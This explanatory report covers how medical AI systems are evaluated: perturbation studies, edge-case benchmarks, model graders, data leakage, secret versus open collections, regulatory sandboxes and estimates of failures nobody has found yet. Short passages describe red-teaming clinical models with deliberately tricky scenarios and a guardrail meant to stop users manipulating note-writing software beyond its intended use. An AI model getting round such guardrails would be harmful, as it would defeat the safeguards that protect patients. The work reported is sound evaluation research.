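It's also easy to change more than one thing by accident. The published example of a demographic change turns a 45-year-old male engineer with crushing chest pain into a 68-year-old female cleaner who complains mainly of itchy feet and says her chest felt "a bit tight". If the answers differ, the cause could be the patient's sex, age, job or description of the pain, and age matters to a doctor assessing chest pain. Depending on the model, 4 to 13 of the 40 pairs showed a large difference in the facts extracted. If the other pairs resemble the published one, those figures are poor evidence of bias.

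Cortico Health Technologies made a cleaner change by adding one line to each of its 900 cases, giving a harmless condition as the doctor's working diagnosis, to test whether this would stop a model from raising the alarm. The line had no reliable effect on any of the seven models tested. In an earlier round with 204 scored cases, it had seemed to improve the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.3, but the improvement disappeared in the larger sample.

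If there are enough pairs and the versions differ in only one way, that difference is the cause of any change in the error rate. This is a major advantage of invented cases, because collections of real patients rarely allow such a comparison. But the experiment doesn't measure how often the difference occurs in practice. Suppose a contradictory account makes a system wrong for 27% of the patients it would otherwise have got right. That would cause about 3 extra errors per 1,000 patients if 1 patient in 100 gives such an account, and 54 if 1 in 5 does. Estimating the real number requires counting contradictory accounts in real consultations.

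### How people respond to the same changes

A change in a system's answer looks worse if doctors would have given the same advice for both versions of a case. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on 800 versions of 200 cases. They changed or removed the patient's gender, made the language more hesitant or more colourful, or turned the case into a conversation or a summary. Readers and models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed something further such as a test or referral. The readers were 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians, and the models were GPT-4 and three others of its period.

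The students' advice changed most when they read a summary. They recommended managing at home over 30% more often than for the original case, and tests or other resources about 20% less often. To produce the summary, one copy of GPT-4 interviewed another that played the patient, and GPT-4 then condensed the patient's replies. If the interviewer never asked about a symptom, the summary wouldn't mention it. The students may therefore have responded sensibly to incomplete information, in which case the failure was in the software that produced the summary.

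Gourabathina and colleagues also conclude that gender and style affected the models more than the students. They base this on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the answer to one version helps predict the answer to the other. It is a poor measure of stability for a model that nearly always gives the same answer. A model that never recommends managing at home is perfectly stable, yet its mutual information is zero. The models recommended managing at home very rarely and further resources almost always, which may explain their low values.

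The students often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.2 and 0.4, and lower for the summaries. No student saw two versions of the same case, so none could recognise it, but this also meant that some apparent changes of mind were differences between students. Repeating the study with experienced doctors and current models would be useful.

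### Turning mistakes into questions

A model can produce test cases much faster than a doctor. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) describe how the company Lumos AI made thousands of questions from mistakes in simulated consultations.

One language model plays the patient and another plays the doctor. Two model graders then score the conversation on many aspects of care, and another step extracts a specific mistake from the low scores. In one conversation, the simulated doctor proposed an antidepressant to a patient taking ibuprofen and said there were no major interactions, although the combination raises the risk of stomach bleeding. A model then rewrites the patient's side of the conversation as a single question meant to provoke the same mistake.

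The pipeline puts each question to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and keeps the question if either model repeats the mistake. If neither does, a model can write a harder version for another try. Of 7,010 mistakes, 3,390 (48%) recurred. The rate was 74% for mistakes about patient safety and triage and 3% for those about lifestyle advice.

Medical experts checked 299 of the questions, along with the mistakes behind them, and confirmed 215, or 211 after removing duplicates. They rejected the other 28%. If the 3,091 unchecked questions are about as good, roughly 870 of them are faulty, so a hospital should be wary of using the full set without its own review.

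The company then tested 12 models on the confirmed questions. GPT-5.2 did best, with 53% correct, and Mistral Large did worst, with 13%. Proniakin and colleagues warn that the selection favours questions that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had already failed, which may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 20%. Models that fail in different ways from those two have an advantage. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model is safest, but the questions could help a developer check whether a new version still makes the old mistakes.

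Reducing a conversation to one question can also change what the test measures. Several test questions require a full suicide risk assessment, which a doctor does by asking questions and listening to the replies. A system that begins with one gentle question may be responding correctly and still fail the test. The collection is also repetitive, with about 11 near-duplicates on suicide risk alone.

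### Looking for the worst answer

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, by Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, reports a study by John Snow Labs, which sells healthcare AI software. Three clinicians prepared 1,500 scenarios on nine topics, including clinical accuracy, privacy, bias and ethics. The team tested 11 models on 690 of these scenarios, chosen at random. Many scenarios contained a deliberate difficulty, such as missing context or conflicting details.

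Average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 out of 1, but three models, including Claude Opus 4.1 with an average of 0.97, scored zero on at least one scenario. Feier and colleagues conclude that the spread of scores and the worst score are better indicators of clinical reliability than the average.

A good average can hide a dangerous answer, but the worst score is an unreliable basis for comparing models because it depends on one answer out of 690. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model in the study, never scored below 0.53. Judged only by worst score, it would tie with GPT-5 and beat Claude Opus 4.1, but few doctors would choose it for that reason. When an answer scores zero, it is more useful to read it, find out what went wrong and write more test cases like the one that produced it.

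HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests for bad answers by repeating the same question. Each of its 5,000 health conversations has its own rubric, a list of criteria that earn or lose points. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. A "Hard" subset contains 1,000 conversations that were difficult for the leading models of the time. Like the Lumos questions, this subset is an edge-case collection in the sense of "difficult for the model", and other conversations may be harder for newer models.

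The tester calculates HealthBench's worst-of-k score by asking each question k times, keeping the lowest score for each question and averaging these lowest scores. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance fell by a third on this measure.

If each answer has a 95% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that 16 answers are all safe is 0.95^16, or 44%. A system that always fails on 5% of the questions and never fails on the rest has the same average, but its worst-of-16 result is still 95%. Comparing the average with the worst-of-16 result therefore helps to tell a system that fails unpredictably from one that always fails the same patients. A system that always fails the same patients has a clear failure mode that a tester can look for, while an unpredictable one can pass a safety test and then fail it when the test is repeated.

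Points earned on one HealthBench criterion can offset points lost on another, so a low score does not necessarily mean that an answer is dangerous. An answer might lose points for not mentioning an ambulance but earn others for being clear and thorough. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese collection of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, instead sets a threshold for how much of the rubric an answer must cover.

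### Grading by another model

Doctors would take too long to check tens of thousands of criteria by hand, so most of these tests use a language model to grade answers. Testers usually justify this by showing that the model agrees with doctors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement between HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement among physicians.

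GPT-4.1 also had a macro F1 score of 0.709. F1 combines the share of a grader's verdicts that are right with the share of the true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

So GPT-4.1 is roughly as good a grader as another physician, but that is a modest standard, because physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 answers and criteria they graded, most of which had only two graders. The rate was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referral, where clear verdicts matter most in a safety test. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty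 made no measurable difference. Test writers can therefore reduce some of the disagreement by writing clearer cases, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Other tests report higher agreement. In *MedRealMM* (2026), three model graders applied 1,797 criteria to answers from Claude Opus 4.7, and their average scores differed by less than 3%. The graders' agreement with one another was above 0.8 on a scale that corrects for chance, and their agreement with a panel of physicians was about as high. Shen and colleagues report agreement between 0.78 and 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.6 and two senior clinicians. These figures are encouraging, but the tasks differ, and it is easier to agree on whether an answer mentions chest pain than on whether its advice is safe.

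High average agreement can also hide errors on the answers that matter most. In the red-teaming study, GPT-5 graded the answers first, and people then reviewed 760 of them, about 10% of the total, including all the high-risk ones. Most of their corrections concerned dangerous situations such as chest pain and suicidal thoughts. GPT-5 tended to overrate sympathetic answers that left out the necessary safety step. It was also one of the 11 models compared, which is another reason for human review.

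The rubric itself can be at fault. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examines criteria that combine several demands, so that a grader must give a single verdict on an answer that meets only some of them. It tests for this problem by splitting the criteria and grading the parts separately.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used perturbation to test the grading. They took a model's answers to questions from HealthBench and two similar collections, had another model insert one medical error into each, and graded both versions. Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. However, the two versions often received the same score. In the paper's opening example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scores the same as the safe one.

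This is probably because the grader only checks what is on the list. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts. Among the errors hardest to spot, the share of pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding a criterion for a known type of error helped the grader catch it, but someone had to think of the error first, as in an FMEA. Checking the answers against medical sources caught some errors the rubrics missed, but it also flagged some of the original answers.

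## How collections are shared, kept secret and maintained

Doctors can correct a test case only if they can read it. But once a case is public, developers may train a model on it, either deliberately or because it was in text they collected from the web, and the model can then pass by reproducing the answer from its training data. A held-out case, which its owner keeps unpublished, stays a fair test for longer, but outsiders have to trust that its answer is right.

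### How much leakage raises scores

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that language models given extra training on medical writing had memorised 10% to 20% of the 30-token passages tested.

It is harder to tell how much this raises test scores, because outsiders rarely know what a model trained on. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for indirect signs by showing twelve models only the answer options for 2,576 questions from three public medical collections and asking them to reconstruct each question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the worst 9.3%. On average, the models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others. The gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without seeing the options.

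The effect on a model's total score is smaller. If a model can reconstruct 26.8% of the questions and scores 7.4 points higher on them (the average gap), its total is only about 2 points higher than its score on the rest (0.268 × 7.4). Those 2 points may not come from memory, since easy questions are probably easier to reconstruct too. But a model may have seen questions that it failed to reconstruct, so memory could also add more than 2 points.

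In the study, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the researchers withheld the answer options. The drop shows how much the options help, but it is not evidence of leakage, because the options would help even if no model had ever seen the questions.

Rewording a familiar question is a more direct test. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models scored an average of 7.0 points lower on 100 reworded questions from MMLU, a general exam-style collection. Scores fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, but the six subjects had only about 17 questions each, and rewording can make a question harder. In medicine, Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bedi and colleagues in which accuracy fell when familiar answer options were changed or removed.

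Memorising a few questions hardly affects a model's score on an exam with thousands of them, but in a small edge-case collection, a model that has memorised four of 32 cases can gain up to 12.5 percentage points.

### Secret, open and in-house collections

Sharma and colleagues published four of ClinEdge's 32 cases in full and held back the other 28. They describe failures on those 28 only in general terms, and developers have to contact the team to test a model on them. The scoring rules and the catalogue of failure modes are public.

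The held-out cases are not fully secret. One of them is a multiple-choice version of a published case about a patient with a broken thigh bone and kneecap. Both use the same X-ray, so a model trained on the published case would have learned what to look for in the held-out one. The team also entered all 28 held-out cases into seven companies' public chat services, which gave those companies the questions and images, though not the marking. According to the paper, anyone can replay all 224 conversations through saved links. Making those links public would reveal the held-out questions, but keeping them private would prevent outsiders from checking the grades.

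Keeping test cases secret doesn't stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true pass rate of 21%. If the cases are equally hard and the results independent, there is about a 66% chance that at least one version will pass 10 or more of the 28 cases (36%). Whoever keeps the cases therefore needs to limit the number of tests or publish every result.

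Ozkan published the 44 cases in MedFailBench under an open licence, so anyone may copy them. Each release has a version number. Ozkan plans to collect objections in a public forum on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Objectors would describe the failure and its clinical context, propose a different label and give their evidence. Accepted changes would go into monthly releases, with a log crediting the people who suggested them.

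This process is a good way to find mistakes in a collection that only one doctor reviewed, if enough doctors take part. Ozkan acknowledges that nobody has tried it with many objections. Developers can also train on all 44 cases, so a high score from a future model would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

Trillium Health Partners, the Canadian hospital group with the chest X-ray collection, kept its films in house but published its method, including the categories, search words and sample sizes. Another hospital can't check the labels or run software on the films, but it can follow the method with its own patients. That may even be better for deciding what to buy, since results from one hospital can be misleading at another, as happened with the hip-fracture detector's sensitivity at Stanford. But every hospital has to repeat the work, and a small clinic might need years to find enough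 rare cases.

### What a reusable record contains

A second hospital can use a shared case only if the record shows what the case tests and where the answer came from. Researchers often describe whole datasets on a standard form called a dataset card. The Radiological Society of North America publishes these cards in its Atlas, including one for the *Trillium Health Partners Adult Posteroanterior Chest Radiograph External Test Set (2016–2020)* (Ahluwalia, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023). This dataset is separate from the edge-case collection but comes from the same hospital group. The table compares its card with an invented record for a single edge case.

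| Field | Invented record for one X-ray | Atlas card for the Trillium dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Hip X-ray showing one thin screw | Chest X-rays of adults, taken from back to front |
| Ground truth and its source | Fracture beside the screw, confirmed by the surgeon | Labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports |
| Intended use | Flagging hip fractures in emergency patients | Testing chest X-ray classifiers |
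| Severity | High, because a miss delays surgery | No field |
| Failure mode | Metalwork gets past the screening model | No field |
| Provenance | One hospital, 2025, found through an incident report | Consecutive X-rays from a three-site hospital system, 2016–2020 |
| Version | 1.1, after a second surgeon corrected the fracture's location | Publication date but no version number |

The card discloses that the software's labels were 94% accurate on 502 reports that people had also labelled by hand, with known errors on wording about enlarged hearts and on subtle negations. A flawless classifier would therefore disagree with about 6% of labels like these. The card also discloses that the dataset leaves out images that one or more of the tested algorithms could not read, though edge-case testers would want to see them.

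The card does not give the number of patients, and one patient may have contributed several X-rays, so a tester who treats the X-rays as independent will calculate confidence intervals that are too narrow. Leaving out the severity and failure-mode fields is reasonable for a dataset of ordinary X-rays, but an edge-case collection needs both.

Version numbers matter most in small collections. If a curator corrects the answers to two of 44 cases, a model's score can change by 4.5 percentage points even though the model is the same.

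### Testing under a regulator

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and officials study how existing rules apply to particular products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven products from 51 applications, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

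The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* makes clear that the developers carried out all the tests and analysis themselves, while the regulator helped to frame the questions and advised on methods. The Airlock is therefore not independent testing. When it announced the pilot, the MHRA said that selection for the programme was not regulatory approval.

Tortus, which makes software that writes notes from consultations, tested a guardrail meant to stop people from manipulating the software into doing work outside its intended use. The guardrail worked in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real consultations, because real users weren't trying to manipulate anything. It would have scored well on a collection full of hostile prompts, but such a collection would have missed the variation in ordinary use. The MHRA also reports that the share of real notes with possible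 out-of-scope content fell from about 39% to 20% with guardrails active. Most of that improvement probably came from a second mechanism, which removes invented content.

Panakeia, a company whose software reads slides of bowel cancer tissue, proposed a national reference dataset that would include borderline cases and variation between laboratories. Participants in the Airlock's workshops asked who would own and maintain it, whether access should be open or restricted, and how patients could opt out. The MHRA warns that such a dataset could go out of date, and that developers might overfit to it (tune their software to its particular cases) if they used it for both development and assessment. It also says a national dataset may not replace testing at each hospital.

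### The American laboratories that never became a network

In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, wanted outside laboratories to do the testing. In December 2023, it called for a shared network, arguing that independent testing would reduce bias and make developers accountable, according to *Viewpoint* in Becker's Hospital Review. CHAI promised common standards and public results in its plan, *Building Trust in Health AI*.

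CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of roughly 30 laboratories, with two running by the end of 2024. In October 2024, CHAI's members were still discussing who would pay for the tests, how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest, and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the plan collapsed in early 2025. Anderson said hospitals cared more about monitoring AI after buying it than about testing it beforehand. One well-resourced hospital was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

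The closest thing to a surviving laboratory is a partnership announced in May 2025 with the company BeeKeeperAI. It tests heart failure models on patient data from two medical schools in a secure environment. In principle, such an environment could also let ClinEdge avoid sending secret cases to the companies under test.

But the terms are weaker than those of the original plan. In CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers*, the developer approves the parameters that the performance report must meet, and publication is optional. Developers can therefore keep poor results private, so hospitals will see a flattering selection of results.

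### Turning one hospital's error into a shared case

Suppose the hip-fracture software misses a break beside a screw and the patient goes home. Before other hospitals can test their own systems on the case, someone has to recognise that the software contributed to the error and save the X-ray, the software's answer and its version number. A curator must then remove identifying details, ask a surgeon to confirm the ground truth, and run the case again to see whether the error recurs.

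The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and CHAI published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in 2025. The guidance covers how hospitals use AI and does not attempt to validate the tools themselves. It encourages hospitals to submit de-identified reports of near misses, unsafe recommendations and performance failures. According to the National Law Review's summary, hospitals can use Patient Safety Organizations (which collect safety reports in confidence), the Joint Commission's own process for serious events, or CHAI's Health AI Registry, which pools blinded reports.

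Reporting is voluntary because the guidance aims to avoid new regulatory burdens, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. The reports' larger limitation for testers is that a blinded description of an error can't serve as a test case, because a tester needs the X-ray and needs to know which software failed on it.

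Privacy is the most difficult obstacle, because the more unusual a patient is, the more useful the case and the easier the person is to recognise. Duane Morris, another law firm, lists data-sharing terms from the guidance that include sending only the minimum necessary data and banning re-identification. These terms protect patients, but a hospital that applies the minimum strictly might leave out the image. To test a chatbot, a doctor can write an invented patient with the same key features, but a convincing invented X-ray is much harder to make.

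Liability may also discourage hospitals from sharing details of failures. A detailed account of how software contributed to an injury could help a patient who sues, so a hospital's lawyers may prefer a vague report. Confidential reporting channels reduce this worry, but they help less if the goal is to publish the case.

Vendor contracts could make it easier or harder for hospitals to share failures. Katten advises hospitals to discuss responsibility for monitoring when they negotiate a purchase. Hospitals should also negotiate the right to keep the software's outputs and share its failures then, because a vendor has little reason to offer this later.

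People describe the same failure in different words. When ChatGPT Health told patients with severe asthma to see a doctor in a day or two, the researchers called it under-triage. Ozkan would label it "missed urgent escalation", and the NOHARM researchers would count it as an error of omission. A curator who searches a registry for one of these terms will miss reports that use the others. A short shared list of failure modes, with room for a free-text description, would solve most of this problem.

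### Who should keep the cases

Sharma and colleagues, who may sell graded evaluations on ClinEdge's held-out cases, state that no company whose system they tested funded or influenced the work. Still, publishing poor results helps show a need for such evaluations, while paying customers would prefer good grades. Nothing suggests that either incentive affected the study, but outsiders cannot easily rule this out while the cases are secret.

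An intermediary can also have conflicts of interest. Fierce Healthcare reports that some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, and that CHAI's founding health systems pledged $1.25 million. Critics, including the venture capital firm a16z, argued that large technology companies and Mayo Clinic would gain control over which products reached the market. In October 2025, two senior US health officials wrote that the government would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories it could not hold accountable.

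There are still good reasons to have a standing independent evaluator. It could hide the test cases from developers while letting outside doctors inspect them under a confidentiality agreement, which would resolve much of the conflict between secrecy and checking. It could also record every test, correct mistakes, and replace cases that have leaked. On a smaller scale, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has run pilots towards a shared assurance laboratory for researchers, and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* describes a state pilot with up to five independent verification organisations.

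Most of the objections concern who would run and pay for the evaluator. Public funding with published accounts, or fees that don't depend on the result, could meet them, though the American experience suggests that agreeing on either would be difficult. Critics are right that hospitals must still test locally, but this mainly limits what the evaluator should do. Each hospital has plenty of ordinary patients for setting thresholds and estimating everyday error rates, but very few with any particular rare condition, so the rare cases are the ones worth pooling.

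## What the collections leave out

Anyone who wants to pool rare cases needs to know which kinds existing tests lack. Several research groups have counted what those tests contain, regardless of how models scored on them.

### A count of 18,707 health questions

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined six public benchmarks of questions from ordinary people. The questions came from search engines, a medical forum, HealthBench, and two sets about sleep and fitness data from wearable devices. The researchers, all Apple employees, removed 1,327 questions that seemed to come from health professionals, which left 18,707.

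The researchers coded each question on 16 fields in three groups, although their table lists 17. The context fields include the patient's age group, the number of turns in the conversation and any measurements. The topic fields cover the body system, the specialty and any high-priority disease. The intent fields record what the person wants to know and how risky the question seems. A coder given the invented question "My mother is 78 and her potassium is 6.1. Does she need to go to hospital?" would record an older adult, a single turn, a laboratory result, a question about urgency and a high risk.

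| Content | Questions | Share of 18,707 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 981 | 5.2% |
| Imaging reports | 702 | 3.8% |
| Text copied from medical records | 110 | 0.6% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 73 | 0.39% |
| Self-harm | 36 | 0.19% |
| Managing a chronic disease | 1,037 | 5.5% |
| Prevention | 513 | 2.7% |
| Children | 1,190 | 6.4% |
| People over 65 | 861 | 4.6% |

GPT-5.2 coded the questions, except for the wearable-device ones, which a simple program labelled. On HealthBench, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same codes 90% of the time. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 80 questions and judged 97% of the codes reasonable. Their review is good evidence for the common codes but provides little evidence about the rare ones, since 80 questions may include none about suicide. Claude's content filter also blocked 33 questions, some of them about dangerous pathogens, so an automated audit can lose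 sensitive cases.

The low figures for children and older people partly reflect missing information. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) found that only 1,030 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations mention the patient's age, and half of those concern someone under 18 or over 65. The bigger gap is the thousands of questions that give no age, which Rajkomar and colleagues count as coming from a standard adult.

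Rajkomar and colleagues also compare the questions with visits to US doctors' offices, where chronic disease is the main reason for 39% of visits. They acknowledge that this comparison is rough, because people may ask a chatbot about different things. A sample of real chatbot conversations would be a better comparison.

Matching the real proportion of questions about suicidal thoughts wouldn't be enough to show that a chatbot handles them safely. Of the 73 questions, 62 were forum posts and only nine came from the group that includes HealthBench's conversations. A chatbot that handled all nine safely could still have a failure rate as high as 28% (the exact 95% upper bound).

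Rajkomar and colleagues did not test any models. They argue that there is no evidence either way for the neglected categories. That is nearly true for suicidal conversations, but 981 questions with laboratory results are plenty to measure a failure rate. The average score hides that rate, and reporting those questions separately would show it without anyone having to write new cases.

### Specialties, languages and users

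*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks. Diseases of the muscles, bones and joints appeared in 16 and skin diseases in 15, while mental disorders, blood diseases and immune diseases appeared in few. The paper attributes this to the supply of data. Researchers can download public collections of X-rays and skin photographs, but a case of depression depends on interviews and a life history, which are hard to standardise. Few benchmarks covered rehabilitation, occupational health or child health either.

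English appeared in 45 of the 56 benchmarks and Chinese in 17. Other languages, including Arabic, Portuguese and Hindi, typically appeared in two to six. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, counted a total of 45 languages and 172 specialties across 39 benchmarks, but 21 of the 39 were entirely in English. The review probably missed some benchmarks, because its search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, returned only four records.

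*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports large differences in performance between languages, with particular problems in those that have little digital text. Translation is the cheapest remedy. For *HealMed* (2026), researchers machine-translated 1,000 English examples into eight languages, including Swahili and Zulu, and two bilingual medical experts checked each translation. The Zulu versions test whether a model understands the language, but the patients are still those of the English originals. A clinic in rural South Africa would also want cases that reflect its own diseases, drugs and distances to hospital.

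Some cases are left out because the tests containing them are too easy. *InclusionMed* (2026) started with 388 candidate benchmarks and sorted them by user (patients and the public, health professionals, or administrators) and by what the AI has to do (know facts, reason, or carry out tasks). Eight passed the audit. *InclusionMed* then dropped three because models scored close to the maximum, and HealthBench because models' scores on it differed too little. With one private benchmark added, the final set covered three of the nine combinations of user and task, none of them for patients and the public.

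Dropping tests that every model passes makes sense for ranking models, but it can be a mistake for safety. A hospital wants to know that a chatbot recognises a stroke, even if every rival does too. Keeping these tests can also reveal when a new version of a model has become worse.

### Why the same kinds of case go missing

The public benchmarks contain many benign cases. Rajkomar and colleagues coded 72.7% of the questions as low-risk, though about a quarter of those are the wearable-device questions, which the program labelled low-risk automatically. Questions about sleep hygiene don't test whether a chatbot sends healthy people to hospital. Testing that requires harmless complaints that resemble dangerous ones, and edge-case collections contain few of these because curators usually start from cases of harm, such as a missed heart attack that led to an incident report. A needless trip to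 the emergency department usually leaves the patient with a bill and lost time, but produces no such report.

Conversations with several turns are scarce because they are awkward to test. A patient's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply, so the tester needs a person or another model to play the patient. Only about 1,500 of the 18,707 questions had more than one turn. By this coding, more than 2,100 of HealthBench's consumer entries must have been single messages, although researchers often describe it as a set of multi-turn conversations.

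Some tests avoid the difficulty by supplying the earlier turns. In HealthBench Professional, a related set of 525 cases from clinicians, the model writes only the next reply, so it never has to continue from its own bad question. Gong and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written vignettes to 62.7% in dialogues. One likely cause, according to *LiveMedBench* (2026), is that even the best models often fail to ask for missing information before giving advice.

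Test collections leave out faulty input from hospital software when curators discard incomplete records or a reviewer fills the gaps so that the question has a definite answer. Invented records can be even cleaner. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) warns that data entered for demonstrations can have unrealistically few unknown or ambiguous values. A tester can put the faults back by deleting a result, attaching another patient's scan or changing a unit. If the record gives a 70 kg man's weight as 154 because someone entered pounds, a system that assumes kilograms will calculate a weight-based dose at 2.2 times the correct amount.

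Few benchmarks include such changes. Chen and colleagues found no test of robustness to altered input in 50 of the 56 benchmarks, and no test of whether a model can express uncertainty in 51. They relied on published documents and scored anything undocumented as absent, so the true figures may be slightly better. Gong and colleagues found only three knowledge-based benchmarks in which "insufficient information" could be a correct answer. On all the others, a model that guesses will outscore one that flags the record as incomplete.

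Test collections also leave out the doctors who use the software. If software misses five of every 100 fractures, careful doctors might catch four of those five, while doctors who trust the software might catch only one. The software's test score is the same in both cases, but four patients go home with an undiagnosed fracture instead of one. Staff can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct warning because they have learned to ignore such warnings. Testing for either problem requires clinicians' time and a realistic screen, which cost far more than running a file of questions. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites a review by Bedi and colleagues of 519 studies, only 4.6% of which considered deployment.

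Test collections leave out changes that happen after the curator finishes. A hospital can rerun the old cases when the company updates the model, but it needs new cases when its patients change. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) takes all its patient data from one Boston teaching hospital between about 2008 and 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic, and warns that its results may not hold for community hospitals or other countries. Keeping a collection current takes money long after the paper is published, and Chen and colleagues found no clear maintenance plan for 45 of the 56 benchmarks.

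The last group consists of failures that no curator imagined. Even the failures curators can imagine quickly outnumber the test cases. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) has 96 questions covering five specialties, three types of query and eight types of error. Those categories allow 120 combinations (5 × 3 × 8), so if each question covers one combination, at least 24 are untested. Nobody can list the categories that the curators didn't think of, but statisticians have ways to estimate how much is missing.

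### Estimating the failures that two teams missed

A hospital can estimate the total number of failures from two lists of them, using a method called capture–recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second.

Suppose one team lists 50 failures and another, working separately, lists 60, with 20 on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 50, or 40%. If it found 40% of all failures, its 60 must be 40% of the total, which gives

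50 × 60 / 20 = 150

Together the teams listed 90 different failures (50 + 60 − 20). The estimated total is about 150, so about 60 are on neither list. Chance variation in the overlap gives a 95% range of roughly 110 to 185 for the total.

The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a failure the first team found than one it missed. But teams tend to think of the same obvious failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there are 25 obvious failures and 300 obscure ones. Each team lists 20 of the obvious failures, with 16 in common. The first team lists 30 of the obscure ones and the second lists 40, with four in common. The lists again have 50 and 60 entries and share 20, but the true total is 325, and 235 failures are on neither list.

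Mistakes in matching can instead push the estimate up. If the teams word the same failure differently, a clerk may count it as two. An overlap of 15 instead of 20 raises the estimate from 150 to 200. Teams with different expertise may also overlap less than chance would predict. A hospital that recruits one team of radiologists and one of software engineers will get a longer combined list, which is useful, but a less reliable estimate of what is missing.

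### Estimating how often new failures will appear

A hospital may care less about how many failures a collection is missing than about how often it will meet one of them. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published the Good–Turing estimate, which approximates that frequency from a single sample. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how software testers adopted it from ecology by treating each kind of discovery as a species.

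Suppose a hospital sorts a random sample of 100 failures into types, and six of the failures belong to types that appear only once. The hospital can then estimate that 6/100, or 6%, of further failures will be of types not in the sample.

We can see why by taking one failure out of the sample and checking whether its type appears among the other 99. If it doesn't, that failure would have surprised someone who had seen only those 99. Repeating this for all 100 failures gives six surprises, one for each type that appears only once. The figure is rough because six is a small count, and another sample of 100 could easily contain three or ten.

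The 6% is a share of failures, and most conversations don't fail. If the 100 failures came from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, the chance that the next conversation produces a new type of failure is about 6 in 5,000, or one in 830. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate this chance in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. A tester who recalculates it after every conversation, and stops as soon as it looks low, will sometimes stop after a lucky run, so they also calculate an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The real data in their study came from coding assistants, so how well the method works on clinical conversations is still an open question.

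The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. With a few broad categories, such as Ozkan's six safety gates, almost every type will soon have appeared twice, and the estimate will fall towards zero. Sorting the same failures by disease and drug will leave many types with only one example. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if existing safeguards would not deal with it, a definition that suits hospitals well.

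Neither method measures harm. The new types might all be clumsy wording, or one might be a fatal overdose.

### Why the estimates fail for hand-picked cases

In its basic form, the guarantee from Li and colleagues requires independent test inputs drawn from the same mix that the system will meet in use. The curators of an edge-case collection deliberately choose a different mix, so the Good–Turing estimate reflects their choices rather than what happens on the wards. If they gather 20 examples of every failure type they know, no type appears exactly once and the estimate is 0%. If they keep one example of each type, the estimate is 100%.

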